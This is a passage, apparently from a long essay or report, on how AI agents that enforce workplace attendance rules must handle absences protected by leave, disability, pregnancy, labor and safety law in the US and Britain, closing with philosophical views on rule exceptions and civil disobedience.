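An employer that uses a language model to interpret such messages, or a voice agent to collect reasons for absences, will find it harder to claim it didn't know why a worker was absent. Once an employer learns that an absence may qualify for leave, it has five business days to tell the worker whether they are eligible.

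An employer's handbook is a poor guide to what the law protects. *Misled and Misinformed* (2020), a report by the American advocacy group A Better Balance, examined 66 no-fault attendance policies. Only one made clear that workers can use FMLA leave during pregnancy, and some wrongly stated that workers must always get approval in advance. An AI agent instructed to follow only the handbook would repeat these mistakes to every worker who asked.

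Workers must give notice "as soon as practicable", which depends on the facts of each case. For planned treatment, they must give 30 days' notice where possible. In an emergency, they must generally follow the employer's normal call-in procedure once they reasonably can. Under the regulations, a parent who is in the emergency room with a child who has had a severe asthma attack does not have to leave the child to report the absence. If the child needs only an inhaler and some rest at home, the parent should call promptly after the child has used the inhaler.

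If a worker could have given notice on Monday but waits until Wednesday, the employer can delay the protection by two days. This is harsher than the sales convention's rule, because the worker can get points for two days of real illness. But the employer can impose the delay only if the worker actually knew about the notice requirement. A proper poster and handbook entry would establish that knowledge.

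### From the hospital to the corrected record

Suppose the warehouse worker has appendicitis, has worked full-time at a large site for three years, and already has 11 points under SHRM's sample policy. The worker misses Monday's shift and doesn't answer when the agent calls at ten past six. Five points for the absence would bring the total to 16 and trigger a written warning. Because the reason for the absence is still unknown, the agent should mark the shift as unresolved and wait to add the points.

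At two in the afternoon, the worker's sister texts that the operation went well and the hospital is keeping the worker overnight. This is sufficient notice, because an adult relative can give it for a worker who is unable to. A worker who needs emergency treatment also does not have to follow the call-in procedure until they are stable and can use a phone, so both the absence and the missed call are excused. The agent should ask how long the worker expects to be away, but it does not need details of the surgery.

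The employer then has until the following Monday to send the notice of eligibility and explain the worker's rights and duties. It can ask for a medical certification, normally within the same five business days, and must give the worker at least 15 calendar days to return it. If the surgeon leaves a line blank, the employer has to explain in writing what is missing and give the worker seven more days. Once it has enough information, it must tell the worker within five business days whether the absence counts as FMLA leave.

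An employer with reason to doubt a worker's medical certificate can pay for a second opinion and, if the doctors disagree, a binding third one. The worker stays provisionally protected until the doctors decide, so an agent that puts the points back on the worker's record as soon as it has doubts would be acting too early.

The absence adds no points, so the total stays at 11. If the software has already added five, someone must remove them, along with the written warning. In a similar case in the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #28A* (2025), Francesca gets a warning after three late arrivals, one of which was FMLA leave. Her employer must remove the point for that arrival from her record. If the hospital patient's error isn't corrected, two later late arrivals at 3 points each would raise the total from 16 to 22 and lead to dismissal, when the correct total is 17.

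### How points systems conflict with leave law

The regulations forbid employers from counting FMLA leave against workers under no-fault attendance policies. Workers cannot sign this protection away in advance, and a union cannot trade it for another benefit, according to eCFR's *Protection for employees who request leave or otherwise assert FMLA rights*. A worker who taps "I accept" on an attendance policy in an app therefore keeps the protection.

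The rules for removing attendance points are easier to overlook. Many employers remove a point after a period of good attendance, and leave can interrupt that period. The Department of Labor (2018) reviewed a policy under which workers did not earn reductions while on leave. Stone (2018) explains in *Department of Labor Issues Opinion Letter Regarding No-Fault Attendance Policies* that the employer must treat FMLA leave like similar types of leave when it reduces points.

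A year later a federal appeals court considered a stricter policy in *Dyer v. Ventra Sandusky*. The employer removed a point after 30 days of perfect attendance, but FMLA leave reset the count to zero. Rhodes (2019), in *Attendance Policy May Have Violated FMLA*, reports that the court let a dismissed technician who had taken leave for migraines pursue the case. Someone taking leave for a migraine every three weeks would never reach 30 days, so every point from an ordinary late arrival would stay. In a passage quoted in The Employer Handbook's *Vacation Thread*, the court reasoned that the reset denied such workers the flexibility everyone else had. Software can avoid this problem by pausing the count during leave, so a worker who takes three days of leave after 20 days of perfect attendance should come back to day 21.

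New York's labor law goes further, protecting anyone who uses a "legally protected absence" under federal, state or local law. It forbids employers to assess any point that "could subject" such a worker to discipline, according to the text in the New York State Senate's *Penalties and civil action; prohibited retaliation*. Employers can face a civil penalty of $1,000 to $10,000, or up to $20,000 for a repeat violation, and may owe each affected worker up to $20,000 in damages on top of lost pay. The section does not cover employees of the state or its municipalities. Public.Law's *N.Y. Labor Law Section 215*, checked in January 2026, shows no amendment since February 2023.

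Employers in New York can keep their points systems, but a lawyer told SHRM, "The reason for each absence has to be considered." Employers therefore have to ask about the reason, which rules out a strict no-fault policy. Adding points automatically and removing them later is also risky, because the state's statute prohibits assessing points for legally protected absences in the first place. The law firm Littler notes that the statute does not define a legally protected absence and advises reading the term broadly. A supervising agent would therefore need an up-to-date list of leave laws for every city where it operates.

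### Disability and pregnancy: changing the rule for one person

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) applies to employers with at least 15 employees and has no minimum period of service, so it covers many workers whom the FMLA does not. It protects people with an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, if they can do the job's essential duties with or without help. The employer must make a *reasonable accommodation*, a change that lets the person work, unless it would cause *undue hardship*, meaning significant difficulty or expense for an employer of that size. A later start, a swapped shift or unpaid time off for treatment can all be reasonable accommodations.

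The worker and employer find a suitable change through what regulators call the *interactive process*. The worker explains that a medical problem is making part of the job difficult. The employer asks about the limitation, they discuss options, and the employer chooses one that works. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ADA, the worker can make the request in plain English and need not mention the law or use the word "accommodation".

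A worker whose epilepsy medicine makes it very hard to wake before six might tell the agent, "My new tablets knock me out, could I start at eight?" The agent should treat this as a request for accommodation, ask whether starting at eight would solve the problem and how long the change would be needed, and check whether there is useful work on a later shift. An agent that can only excuse or penalize individual late arrivals cannot offer the obvious solution of a later start.

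If time off is itself the accommodation, counting it against the worker is illegal, just as it would be under the FMLA. Ohio Employer Law Blog (2019) discusses an employer that refused someone two days off for medical symptoms despite a doctor's note, and predicts that the employer will have a big problem with the EEOC. But accommodation generally isn't retroactive. A worker who first mentions a disability at the dismissal meeting may be entitled to accommodation from then on, but not to have earlier points erased.

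The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act (PWFA), in force since 2023, extends accommodation to limitations from pregnancy, childbirth and related medical conditions, even when they are minor or temporary. The changes are often simple, such as the water breaks, relief from heavy lifting and time for prenatal appointments that Rahmanan (2026) mentions in *Trump is preparing to cut a pregnancy safety net that barely exists*. The employer cannot make a pregnant worker take leave if another reasonable accommodation would let her keep working, so an agent would be making a mistake if it responded to "I can't lift these boxes" by approving a day off.

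Attendance penalties are a main source of disputes under this law. Law360's *Time Off, Light Duty Denials Drive EEOC Pregnancy Litigation* reports that most of the EEOC's latest cases involve penalties for pregnancy-related absences or resistance to requests for lighter work. HR Brew's *Pregnancy-related discrimination is one Biden-era priority the EEOC hasn’t pivoted from* (2026) reports that the law remained an enforcement priority under the Trump administration.

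The regulations are less settled than the statute. A federal judge in Louisiana struck down the part that covered abortion, Bloomberg Tax reported. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, objects in *Position of Acting Chair Lucas Regarding the Commission’s Final Regulations* that other parts also go beyond what Congress wrote. The agency planned a November 2026 proposal to revise its reading of "pregnancy, childbirth, or related medical conditions," according to J. J. Keller's *The EEOC’s 2026 regulatory agenda includes changes to the PWFA*. A proposal does not change the rules until the agency adopts it, and the agency cannot repeal the statute. An agent can safely treat a prenatal appointment as covered, but should send disputed conditions, such as infertility, to a person who keeps up with the law.

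### Where the protection stops

The ADA does not require an employer to give up an essential part of the job, and courts often treat reliable attendance as essential. In *Samper v. Providence St. Vincent Medical Center* (2012), a neonatal intensive care nurse had fibromyalgia, which causes chronic pain. The hospital allowed five unplanned absences a year, and she wanted an exemption with no clear limit. The appeals court ruled for the hospital because the unit needs specially trained nurses to be present and cannot easily replace them at short notice.

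In *Ward v. Massachusetts Health Research Institute* (2000), another appeals court let a data-entry worker's case go forward. He was often late because his arthritis was worst in the mornings, and the employer had not shown that his work had to be done at particular hours. An agent should therefore look at what goes wrong when this person is late, rather than rely on a punctuality requirement in the job description. The harm from a warehouse picker's absence probably falls somewhere between that of the nurse and that of the data-entry worker, depending on whether a truck is waiting.

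The FMLA has no comparable exception for inconvenience to the employer. In one of the Department of Labor's examples, Tom requests six weeks to care for his wife and is entitled to all six, even though his boss offers two because it is the busy season. An eligible nurse can take FMLA leave for flare-ups, up to the annual limit, even if the ADA would not require the hospital to tolerate the same absences.

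None of these laws protects lateness that has no medical or family cause. If the San Francisco shop worker with the long record of lateness had simply overslept, no leave law would have protected them. The agent should still ask whether something, such as a sleep disorder, is making it hard for the worker to arrive on time. If the worker has a fair chance to answer but does not, the employer can apply its normal rules.

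Software may make a suspicious pattern of absences look like stronger evidence of misuse than it is. The regulations give the example of a worker who has approved leave for migraines and keeps taking it next to scheduled days off. The employer can ask for a new certification sooner than usual, and can send the doctor the absence record to ask whether it fits the condition. An agent that detects such a pattern has grounds to make these requests, but not yet to assign attendance points.

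### The British approach

British law gives ordinary sick days less protection from attendance rules. Many employers take a step such as holding a formal meeting once someone's days off reach a set number, called a trigger point, and they can count genuine illness towards it. They can eventually dismiss someone who is too ill to work, because lack of capability, including through ill health, is a potentially fair reason for dismissal under the Employment Rights Act 1996.

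The employer must act reasonably, however. Tribunals expect it to find out the worker's medical position, consult them and consider them for other jobs. In *BS v Dundee City Council* (2013), a critical question for the Scottish appeal court was whether a reasonable employer would have waited longer for an employee with a long illness to recover. Workers generally need two years' service to claim unfair dismissal, but this is due to fall to six months in January 2027 under the Employment Rights Act 2025.

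Disabled workers have stronger rights from their first day under the Equality Act 2010. A disability is an impairment with a substantial effect on everyday activities that has lasted, or is likely to last, at least 12 months. If an employer gives a warning because of disability-related absence, it has to show that the warning was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Not knowing about the disability is a defence only if the employer could not reasonably have been expected to know, so an employer gains little by building an agent that never asks. The employer must also make reasonable adjustments, which can include a higher trigger point for absence.

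*Griffiths v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2015) shows that it can be uncertain whether an employer must relax its attendance policy for a disabled worker. A civil servant with fibromyalgia got a written warning after a 62-day absence. She asked her employer to withdraw it and to allow her more sick days than other staff before taking further action. The Court of Appeal agreed that the policy put her at a disadvantage and that the duty to make adjustments applied, but it did not consider the changes she wanted reasonable.

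| Law | Who can use it | Can hardship to the employer defeat the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| FMLA | Workers with 12 months' service and 1,250 hours, at larger employers | No, apart from a narrow limit on reinstating some highly paid staff |
| ADA | Disabled workers at employers with 15 or more employees | Yes, if the hardship is undue |
| PWFA | Workers with pregnancy-related limitations at employers of the same size | Yes, if the hardship is undue |
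| New York's points ban | Workers outside state and municipal government | Depends on the law that protects the absence |
| Equality Act 2010 | Disabled workers in Great Britain | Yes, if the treatment is proportionate and no reasonable adjustment would help |

An agent could handle much of the FMLA by classifying absences and tracking deadlines. The British rules, like the ADA, require a judgment about what is reasonable for a particular person in a particular job. An agent can collect the facts for that judgment, but a tribunal will want to know who made it.

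### What the agent may ask and keep

An agent has to ask about health to recognize a protected absence, and it usually records everything workers tell it. American law limits both the questions and the records. Under the ADA, an employer's medical questions to current staff must be job-related and consistent with business necessity. An FMLA certification can cover when the condition began, how long it will probably last, the relevant medical facts and the worker's inability to do the job. The employer cannot demand information about unrelated conditions or anything else the regulations don't list.

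An employer must decide whether an absence counts as FMLA leave using only information from the worker or someone speaking for them. An agent should therefore not try to decide this from location data or social media. Outside information can matter later. For example, if a worker on leave for knee surgery plays in the company softball league, the employer can ask for a new certification.

The employer can check a certificate by having a manager, someone who handles personnel or leave, or its own medical professional contact the doctor's office. The worker's direct supervisor may never do so. The regulations do not mention software, but an agent that assigns someone's shifts and issues their warnings is doing a direct supervisor's job, so the employer should not let it contact the doctor's office.

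Under eCFR's *Recordkeeping requirements*, certifications and medical histories belong in confidential files, separate from the usual personnel records. Where the ADA also applies, supervisors may learn about necessary restrictions and accommodations, but may not see the whole file. A federal law on genetic information further protects family medical history. A worker who says they are taking their mother to a Huntington's disease clinic has revealed something about their own genetic risk, and an ordinary call transcript would record it.

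Legal protection for medical information can be weakest in the first conversation about an absence. In *EEOC v. Thrivent Financial* (2012), a temporary worker missed a day without calling, and a manager emailed to ask what was going on. He replied with a detailed account of his migraines. After he left, his former supervisor apparently mentioned them to people checking his references. The appeals court held that the ADA's confidentiality rule did not apply, because the manager's general question about the absence was not a medical inquiry.

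A voice agent that phones everyone who misses a shift asks that general question hundreds of times a day. Workers will answer as openly as he did, probably without knowing that their answers may have less protection than a doctor's form. The employer can still protect those answers by having the agent send the supervisor only the dates and a status, such as "leave under review", and store medical details where only the people who handle leave can read them. British data-protection law treats health information as a special category and tightly restricts its use in significant decisions that software makes without human involvement.

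## Strikes, protest and refusal of dangerous work

The warehouse workers who walked out over the heat missed their shift together and on purpose, to put pressure on the employer whose rules the supervising agent enforces. American law exempts many such walkouts from punishment, although each of these facts would normally count against a worker. A deliberate breach looks worse than an accidental one, a dozen missing workers disrupt work more than one, and software bought to keep shifts filled isn't designed to make allowances for people who deliberately miss them.

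With the hospital patient, the agent's main problem was that it didn't know the reason for the violation. In a walkout, everyone in the building may know the reason within minutes, and the employer may want to punish the workers because of that reason.

### Seven machinists in a cold shop

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co.* (1962). On January 5, 1959, the temperature in Baltimore fell to 11°F (−12°C). The company's machine shop had no insulation, and the furnace that supplied most of its heat had broken down overnight. The eight machinists on the day shift had no union, and several had complained about the cold before.

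Just before the 7:30 start, a machinist named Caron went into the foreman's office to warm up and found it no warmer. The foreman looked out at the other men huddling together and said that if they had any guts they would go home. Caron went back, told them this, and said he was leaving. They talked it over and decided to go too. One of them later testified that they hoped leaving might get some heat into the plant. The foreman persuaded one man to stay, and the other seven left within minutes.

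A company rule forbade anyone to leave without the foreman's permission. The president arrived at about 8:20, discussed with the general foreman how the walkout would affect discipline and production, and at 9:00 ordered all seven dismissed.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that hears such disputes, ordered the company to take the men back and pay their lost wages. An appeals court refused to enforce the order, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to engage in "concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection", and the Act forbids employers to interfere with that right.

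The Court rejected three arguments against the men. They had made no specific demand, but with nobody to represent them they "had to speak for themselves as best they could". The company was already repairing the furnace, but that showed at most that the walkout was unwise, and a labor dispute can exist whether or not the protest is wise. They had broken the rule against leaving without permission, but such a rule would let a foreman block even the most clearly protected stoppage.

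A supervising agent would therefore be wrong to treat the walkout as a case of necessity, because the statute does not require weighing the harm from the cold against the lost production or asking whether the men could have waited for the furnace.

### What the law protects, and where it stops

The National Labor Relations Act protects a walkout only if workers act together, the dispute is about their pay or working conditions, and they don't use methods that forfeit protection. The Act excludes several groups, including independent contractors, farm workers, government employees and supervisors. Most ride-hailing companies classify their drivers as contractors, so a driver who logs off in protest usually can't rely on the Act.

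The second condition excludes protests about other matters. According to Labor Relations Update's *Employer's Discipline of Employees Engaging in Intermittent Strikes Lawful* (2019), the Act protects a strike for a higher minimum wage but not one over where the employer sells its goods.

The Supreme Court listed conduct that loses legal protection because it is unlawful, violent, in breach of contract or indefensibly disloyal. The NLRB's *The Right to Strike* adds sit-down strikes, in which workers stop work but stay in the plant, and walkouts that fail to take reasonable precautions against imminent damage to the employer's property. Machinists may walk out of a cold shop, for example, but they should first take any molten metal off the heat. A union must give a hospital ten days' written notice of a strike. Employees who break a contractual promise not to strike can lose their jobs. A walkout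 over abnormally dangerous conditions, such as broken ventilation in a spray-painting shop, doesn't break that promise, but the workers need objective evidence of the danger.

The limit on *intermittent strikes*, in which workers plan to strike, return to work and strike again, is the hardest for software to apply. In the NLRB's *Walmart Stores, Inc* (2019), a union-backed group had organized four strikes in about a year. For the third, 100 to 130 employees stayed away for five or six days to demonstrate at the annual shareholders' meeting. Walmart disciplined or dismissed 54 of them under its attendance policy. Two of the three Board members who heard the case found this lawful, even for employees who had never struck before, because the organizers had admitted to a strategy of repeated strikes for the same goal.

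The third member objected that the strikes were months apart, few employees took part and the stores had no serious difficulties. OnLabor's *Making Bad Law Worse* traces the rule to a 1949 Supreme Court case involving 27 stoppages in five months, a much more disruptive campaign.

Counting strikes is a poor way to apply this rule. The majority cited an earlier case in which three strikes within two weeks kept their protection because each had its own cause, and another in which two strikes a few weeks apart lost it because both were part of one wage dispute. An agent with only the attendance records would probably judge the three strikes less likely to be protected than the two.

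Employers generally don't have to pay workers for the hours they are on strike, even when the strike is protected. They can't dismiss workers for striking over conditions, but they can sometimes hire permanent replacements. A scheduling program may therefore offer a striker's shift to someone else, but it may not punish the striker for leaving it.

### The heat walkout

Suppose twelve warehouse workers gather in the car park at 5:45 a.m., agree that the building is too hot and go home. They have acted together over a working condition, and nobody has blocked a door or damaged anything. If they aren't bound by a no-strike clause and don't plan a series of strikes, the Act protects them. The employer may not give them points for the absence, even if its attendance policy is otherwise sound.

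None of them called in. *Washington Aluminum* concerned a rule requiring permission, and a rule requiring only notice conflicts less clearly with the right to strike. But a no-show penalty mostly punishes the absence itself, so the agent should hold those points too and let a lawyer decide whether the failure to call in can still be penalized.

If the building is just as hot the following Tuesday and the same twelve workers leave again, their protection may depend on whether they were already planning the second walkout when they returned from the first. The *Walmart* majority accepted that deciding later to strike again, even over the same demands, is different from planning to do so all along. Clock-in data can't show whether there was such a plan. The agent also can't safely search the workers' messages for one, because an employer can break the law by searching for protected activity.

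### One worker leaves alone

If only one worker goes home, whether the Act applies depends on what else the worker was doing. The NLRB's *Miller Plastic Products, Inc* (2023) involved a company that had dismissed Ronald Vincer in March 2020 for raising concerns about its COVID precautions and its decision to stay open. The Board restored an older test, under which one person's conduct can be "concerted" if the evidence as a whole shows a link to group action, such as an attempt to start it.

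Ambrozaitis and Devlin report in *Third Circuit Affirms NLRB's Totality Evidence Test* that a federal appeals court upheld this test in June 2025 and agreed that Vincer's conduct qualified. The court also found that the Board had not properly considered evidence for the company's defence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

A worker who spent the week discussing the broken fans with colleagues and told the supervisor "we can't work in this" has a good claim to protection under section 7, even if nobody else left. Section 7 does not cover personal grievances, such as that of a worker who just hates hot weather.

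Asking these two workers for their reasons could tell them apart, but it is riskier than asking about an illness. Employees have a right to keep their organizing confidential, and a voice agent that phones twelve absent workers and asks who suggested leaving would be compiling a list of organizers. The agent can ask whether there is a problem at the site that needs attention. If the answer concerns working conditions, the agent should stop asking questions, pass the case to a person, and impose no penalty in the meantime.

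### Refusing dangerous work

A worker acting alone may still have a separate right under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980) concerned an appliance factory in Marion, Ohio, where a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor caught parts that fell from overhead conveyors. Maintenance workers had to clear the screen. Several had fallen partly through it, and one had fallen to the floor and survived. The company began installing stronger mesh, but on June 28, 1974, a worker fell to his death through a section it had not yet replaced.

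On July 7 two maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, told a superintendent that the screen was unsafe. Two days later they asked the plant's safety director how to reach the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). He told them that they "had better stop and think about what [they] were doing", but gave them the contact details, and Deemer called OSHA that day. The following night their foreman told them to do their usual work on a section of the old screen. The foreman had just walked on some of its supporting frames, although after the death the company had forbidden maintenance staff to step on them. The two men refused, and the company sent them home, withheld six hours' pay and put written reprimands in their files.

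The Supreme Court upheld a regulation that protects some workers who refuse dangerous work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exercise of any right afforded by the Act* (2019) states that workers generally have no right under the Act to walk off the job over potentially unsafe conditions, because they can complain or request an inspection. But it protects a worker who refuses in good faith to face what a reasonable person would consider a real danger of death or serious injury, if the worker has no reasonable alternative, there is too little time to remove the danger through official channels, and the worker has, where possible, asked the employer to fix it. The regulation does not entitle the worker to be paid for the refused work.

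| Question | Joint walkout over conditions | Refusal of a dangerous task |
|---|---|---|
| Is one worker enough? | Only with a link to group action | Yes |
| How bad must conditions be? | Discomfort is enough | Real danger of death or serious injury |
| Must the decision be reasonable? | No | Yes |
| Must workers first ask for a correction? | No | Yes, where possible |
| Must they accept safe alternative work? | No | Yes, if it is reasonable |

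A worker who leaves a hot warehouse only because it is unpleasant fails the test in the right-hand column, but one who is dizzy, has stopped sweating and has asked for a break in the shade without getting one probably passes.

Experienced investigators have misapplied these conditions. Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, a memo to OSHA's regional offices, reported a possible misapplication in about 22% of the cases OSHA's review panels discussed in one year. Staff had sometimes entered "invalid work refusal" without collecting the facts needed to decide. In one case, an employer told a labourer to drive a forklift that he said he had never been trained to use, and dismissed him about ten minutes after he refused. OSHA rejected his complaint because he had not called the agency first, but it had not checked whether he had time to call.

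A supervising agent could easily repeat this mistake, since whether a worker contacted OSHA is easier to record as a yes or no than whether there was time to. Garrahan's memo also warns against considering only the refusal. A worker whose refusal isn't legally protected may have complained about the same hazard the week before, and the law protects that complaint separately. An agent should therefore search earlier messages for safety reports before it records insubordination.

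When a worker refuses to drive a forklift, the AI agent can offer another task and block the forklift job until someone has checked the worker's training record. This is more useful than judging the refusal. If the agent just assigns the job to the next person on the list, the danger passes to someone who may be less willing to refuse.

The right to refuse dangerous work doesn't extend to ignoring safety rules. OSHA's *Employee refusal to comply with safety rules* lets employers discipline someone who, for example, won't wear a hard hat, so an agent can't treat every mention of safety as a defence.

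### Unlawful orders and whistleblowers

Some laws protect people who refuse an order because it is illegal. Under the trucking law described in OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks*, a driver may refuse a trip that would violate a federal safety rule for commercial vehicles if they first asked the employer to correct the problem and the employer did not. If an AI dispatcher plans a route that exceeds the legal limit on driving hours, a driver who objects and then parks the truck has this protection. The program may log a refused route even though its own instruction was the violation. Railroad and transit workers have a similar right, and under several other statutes a worker needs only a reasonable belief that the order is unlawful.

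A *whistleblower* reports wrongdoing, whether or not they also refuse to take part in it. OSHA administers more than twenty laws that forbid retaliation against whistleblowers. Reporting can itself break a rule. For example, a worker who sends OSHA photographs of a blocked fire exit may trigger a program that watches for confidential files leaving the company. The program has detected the transfer correctly, but it should not lock the account or start a disciplinary case until someone has considered what the worker sent and to whom.

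Under the 1970 Act, workers normally have only 30 days to complain about a penalty, though the deadline may be extended if the employer concealed the reason for a dismissal or misled them about it. An agent's notice should therefore state which events led to the penalty. A worker who reads only "attendance threshold reached" may not realize for weeks that one of the absences was a refusal to climb onto an unsafe screen.

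### The labor board's memo on algorithmic management

In October 2022 the NLRB's general counsel, who decides which cases the agency prosecutes, addressed this kind of software in *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees* (Abruzzo, 2022). It summarizes existing law and proposes extending it.

She wrote that existing law bars employers from introducing monitoring in response to protected activity, and from disciplining employees who jointly protest against surveillance or a pace of work set by an algorithm. If an algorithm issues discipline based on protected activity, the employer and the company that supplied the software may both be breaking the law.

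She proposed that the Board presume a violation wherever an employer's monitoring and management practices, taken as a whole, would tend to keep a reasonable employee from exercising these rights. The employer could respond by showing that the practices were narrowly tailored to a legitimate need. The Board would then weigh that need against the employees' rights. Even if the employer won, it would normally have to tell employees what technology it used, why, and what it did with the information.

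The Board never adopted this framework. Abruzzo's acting successor, William Cowen, withdrew the memo on February 14, 2025, along with many others. The NLRB's *GC 25-05 Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda* gives the case backlog as the reason and states no objection to her reading of the law. The withdrawal ended the plan to extend the law, but the court and Board decisions she cited remained in force.

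The current general counsel, Crystal Carey, is moving in the other direction on related questions. Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Legal Chief Calls for Lighter Policing of Workplace Rules* (2026) reports that she told regional offices to focus on obviously unlawful rules, after finding many cases with no evidence that the employer had enforced the rule or that it had harmed anyone. In *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026), Carey announced that she would ask the Board to reconsider *Miller Plastic*, the decision on workers who act alone. The memo doesn't mention electronic monitoring. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, the 3–1 Republican majority the Board has had since August 2026 makes changes more likely, but existing precedents apply until the Board overturns them.

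An employer who installs a supervising agent today is therefore less likely to face a test case about surveillance than one who did so in 2022. The risk from giving points to the twelve warehouse workers is much the same, because it comes from a Supreme Court decision that neither the general counsel nor the Board can overturn. A rule about the lone worker should be easy to revise, since that part of the law may soon change.

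### How pattern detection punishes protest by accident

An employer can penalize strikers without anyone deciding to. A simple points program that follows SHRM's sample policy would give each of the twelve strikers 5 points for the missed shift, and any who already had 15 would then have enough points for dismissal.

More sophisticated software may do worse. Suppose each of the twelve misses 5% of shifts, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would miss the same shift by coincidence is 0.05 to the twelfth power, or about one in four quadrillion. A program that looks for anomalies will correctly identify the absences as coordinated. If its designers built it to catch people who fake sickness together or clock in for one another, it will then report the group as suspected cheats, even though the same coordination brings the walkout under section 7.

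Strikers can still face a less visible penalty after a manager deletes their points for the absence. If a program predicts reliability from past absences and offers overtime to the highest scorers, the strikers will get less overtime for months unless the manager also deletes the absence from the program's data.

In the *Walmart* case, Victoria Martinez took part in strike activity on a day when she was not scheduled to work. She called the company's automated absence line anyway, and the system reported an absence. A manager relied on the report and included that day in a warning. The NLRB majority found no violation on this point because including the day was plainly a mistake, made without discriminatory intent.

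Good faith does not always protect an employer. In *NLRB v. Burnup & Sims* (1964), a company dismissed two union organizers because it honestly but wrongly believed that they had threatened to use dynamite. The Supreme Court held the dismissals unlawful whatever the motive. But that company knew the men were organizing, so it is unclear how a court would treat a penalty that software adds before any manager has heard of the walkout. If a manager learns of the walkout and leaves the penalty in place, the employer can hardly claim that the penalty was accidental.

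The simplest safeguard is to hold all penalties when several people from one site or team are absent at once, until a person has found out why. A day's delay in assigning points does little harm, and the safeguard also helps when the cause is a flood. If the absences turn out to be protected, the employer should remove them from every score and from any data used to train later models. The system has to mark the shifts to exclude them, but a label such as "striker" would create a list of strikers, which workers have reason to fear. A neutral code that covers sick leave, strikes and closed roads would exclude the shifts without recording why.

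### Protest that no exemption covers

Supervising agents can also enforce rules on protesters outside work, for example by using cameras to fine people for blocking a road. International law protects many of these protesters. General Comment No. 37 (2020), the UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the right of peaceful assembly in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, does not count pushing and shoving or disruption of traffic as violence. Nor is it unlawful to join a march merely because the authorities were not notified. A single protester is not an assembly but has comparable protection through freedom of expression. American labor law is less generous to a worker who walks out alone. Governments may still restrict assemblies where this is necessary and proportionate, but a camera system that fines everyone standing in a road cannot assess whether a fine meets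 that test.

*Civil disobedience* goes further, because the protester openly breaks a law to object to that law or to some other policy. The Committee accepts that non-violent civil disobedience can fall within the right of assembly. But many people who chain themselves to a gate expect a court to convict them, and some regard accepting the punishment as part of the protest.

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, defended a restricted form of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined it as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that usually aims to change a law or policy. He thought it was justified in a nearly just society when it opposed clear and substantial injustice, normally after legal appeals had failed. Protesters show respect for the legal system as a whole by acting openly and accepting the legal consequences. Rawls thought that courts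 should consider the nature of the act and reduce or sometimes suspend the penalty, so a morally justified act may still receive only leniency from the law.

Kimberley Brownlee argues in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012) that this is too little. She defends a moral right to civil disobedience and legal defences for it. One is an excuse based on the demands of conviction: the law asks too much when it requires people to act against their deepest moral commitments. To qualify as conscientious, people must live consistently with the belief, apply it to others as well as themselves, not evade the risks of acting on it, and try to communicate it, but they need not welcome punishment.

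Her view better explains why a sincere protester differs from someone who breaks the same rule for convenience, even if the protester's cause is mistaken. But people can be sincere about terrible causes, so an employer or a court that adopted her excuse would need to limit it when others get hurt. Rawls's version avoids some of those cases by requiring a real injustice, but the judge must then decide who is right about politics.

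Suppose the warehouse workers sit down beside the conveyor belt for an hour instead of going home, and tell the manager they are protesting the heat. Labor law doesn't protect a sit-down, so the employer may discipline them. Rawls's approach would suggest a reduced penalty, and Brownlee's might excuse them altogether. A supervising agent that works for the employer, a party to the dispute, should not choose between these approaches, but it can record whether the workers gave their reasons, had complained before, stayed to answer for what they did and put anyone in danger. Many disciplinary systems treat a deliberate, admitted violation as the worst kind, so they would penalize the workers most heavily for their openness, which both philosophers count in a protester's favor.

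## Rules without exceptions: what went wrong and what speaks for strictness

Statutes require American employers to make exceptions for some illnesses and protests. For most other reasons, such as a flooded road, employers can choose whether to allow exceptions. Many allow none, and their reasons are better than critics tend to admit. The best evidence on what can go wrong comes from governments that used computers to apply strict rules to the public, because courts, auditors and economists examined the results.

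### Why every general rule misfires

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that lawmakers have to write in universal terms even about matters where no universal statement is correct. They therefore write rules that are right in most cases, knowing that they will sometimes be wrong. He did not blame lawmakers for this, because human affairs are too varied for anyone to do better. His remedy was *equity*. In a case the lawmaker did not foresee, the judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if he had known about it. He compared this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bends to fit the stone.

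Equity means treating a case the rule's author didn't foresee as the author would have wanted, as a manager may do by waiving points for a worker stuck behind a flood. Waiving them for a worker who overslept is leniency, because the author wanted that penalty. Equity can't help anyone whose case the author did foresee. An employer that deliberately adopts a no-fault policy has thought about sick workers and decided to give them points anyway, so only the law or a new policy can protect them.

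H. L. A. Hart went further in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and Hart thought that this leaves their aims partly undecided too. Someone who bans vehicles from a park has decided that quiet matters more than cars, but not whether it matters more than a child's electric toy car, which never occurred to them. There may then be no fact about what the lawmaker would have wanted, and whoever handles the case has to choose.

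Hart argued that a rule can exist even if nobody can list its exceptions, while some legal theorists had concluded that there is then only a pattern in what judges do. He gave the example of a promise to visit a friend. The person who made it may break it if keeping it would mean neglecting someone who is dangerously ill, but people are still bound by their promises in general. "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule," he wrote. Philosophers call such rules *defeasible*, meaning that they settle a case unless a strong enough reason defeats them. Endicott (2001), in *Are there any Rules?*, gives the example of a driver rushing a dying passenger to hospital, who can lawfully go through a red light even if lawmakers never provided for it.

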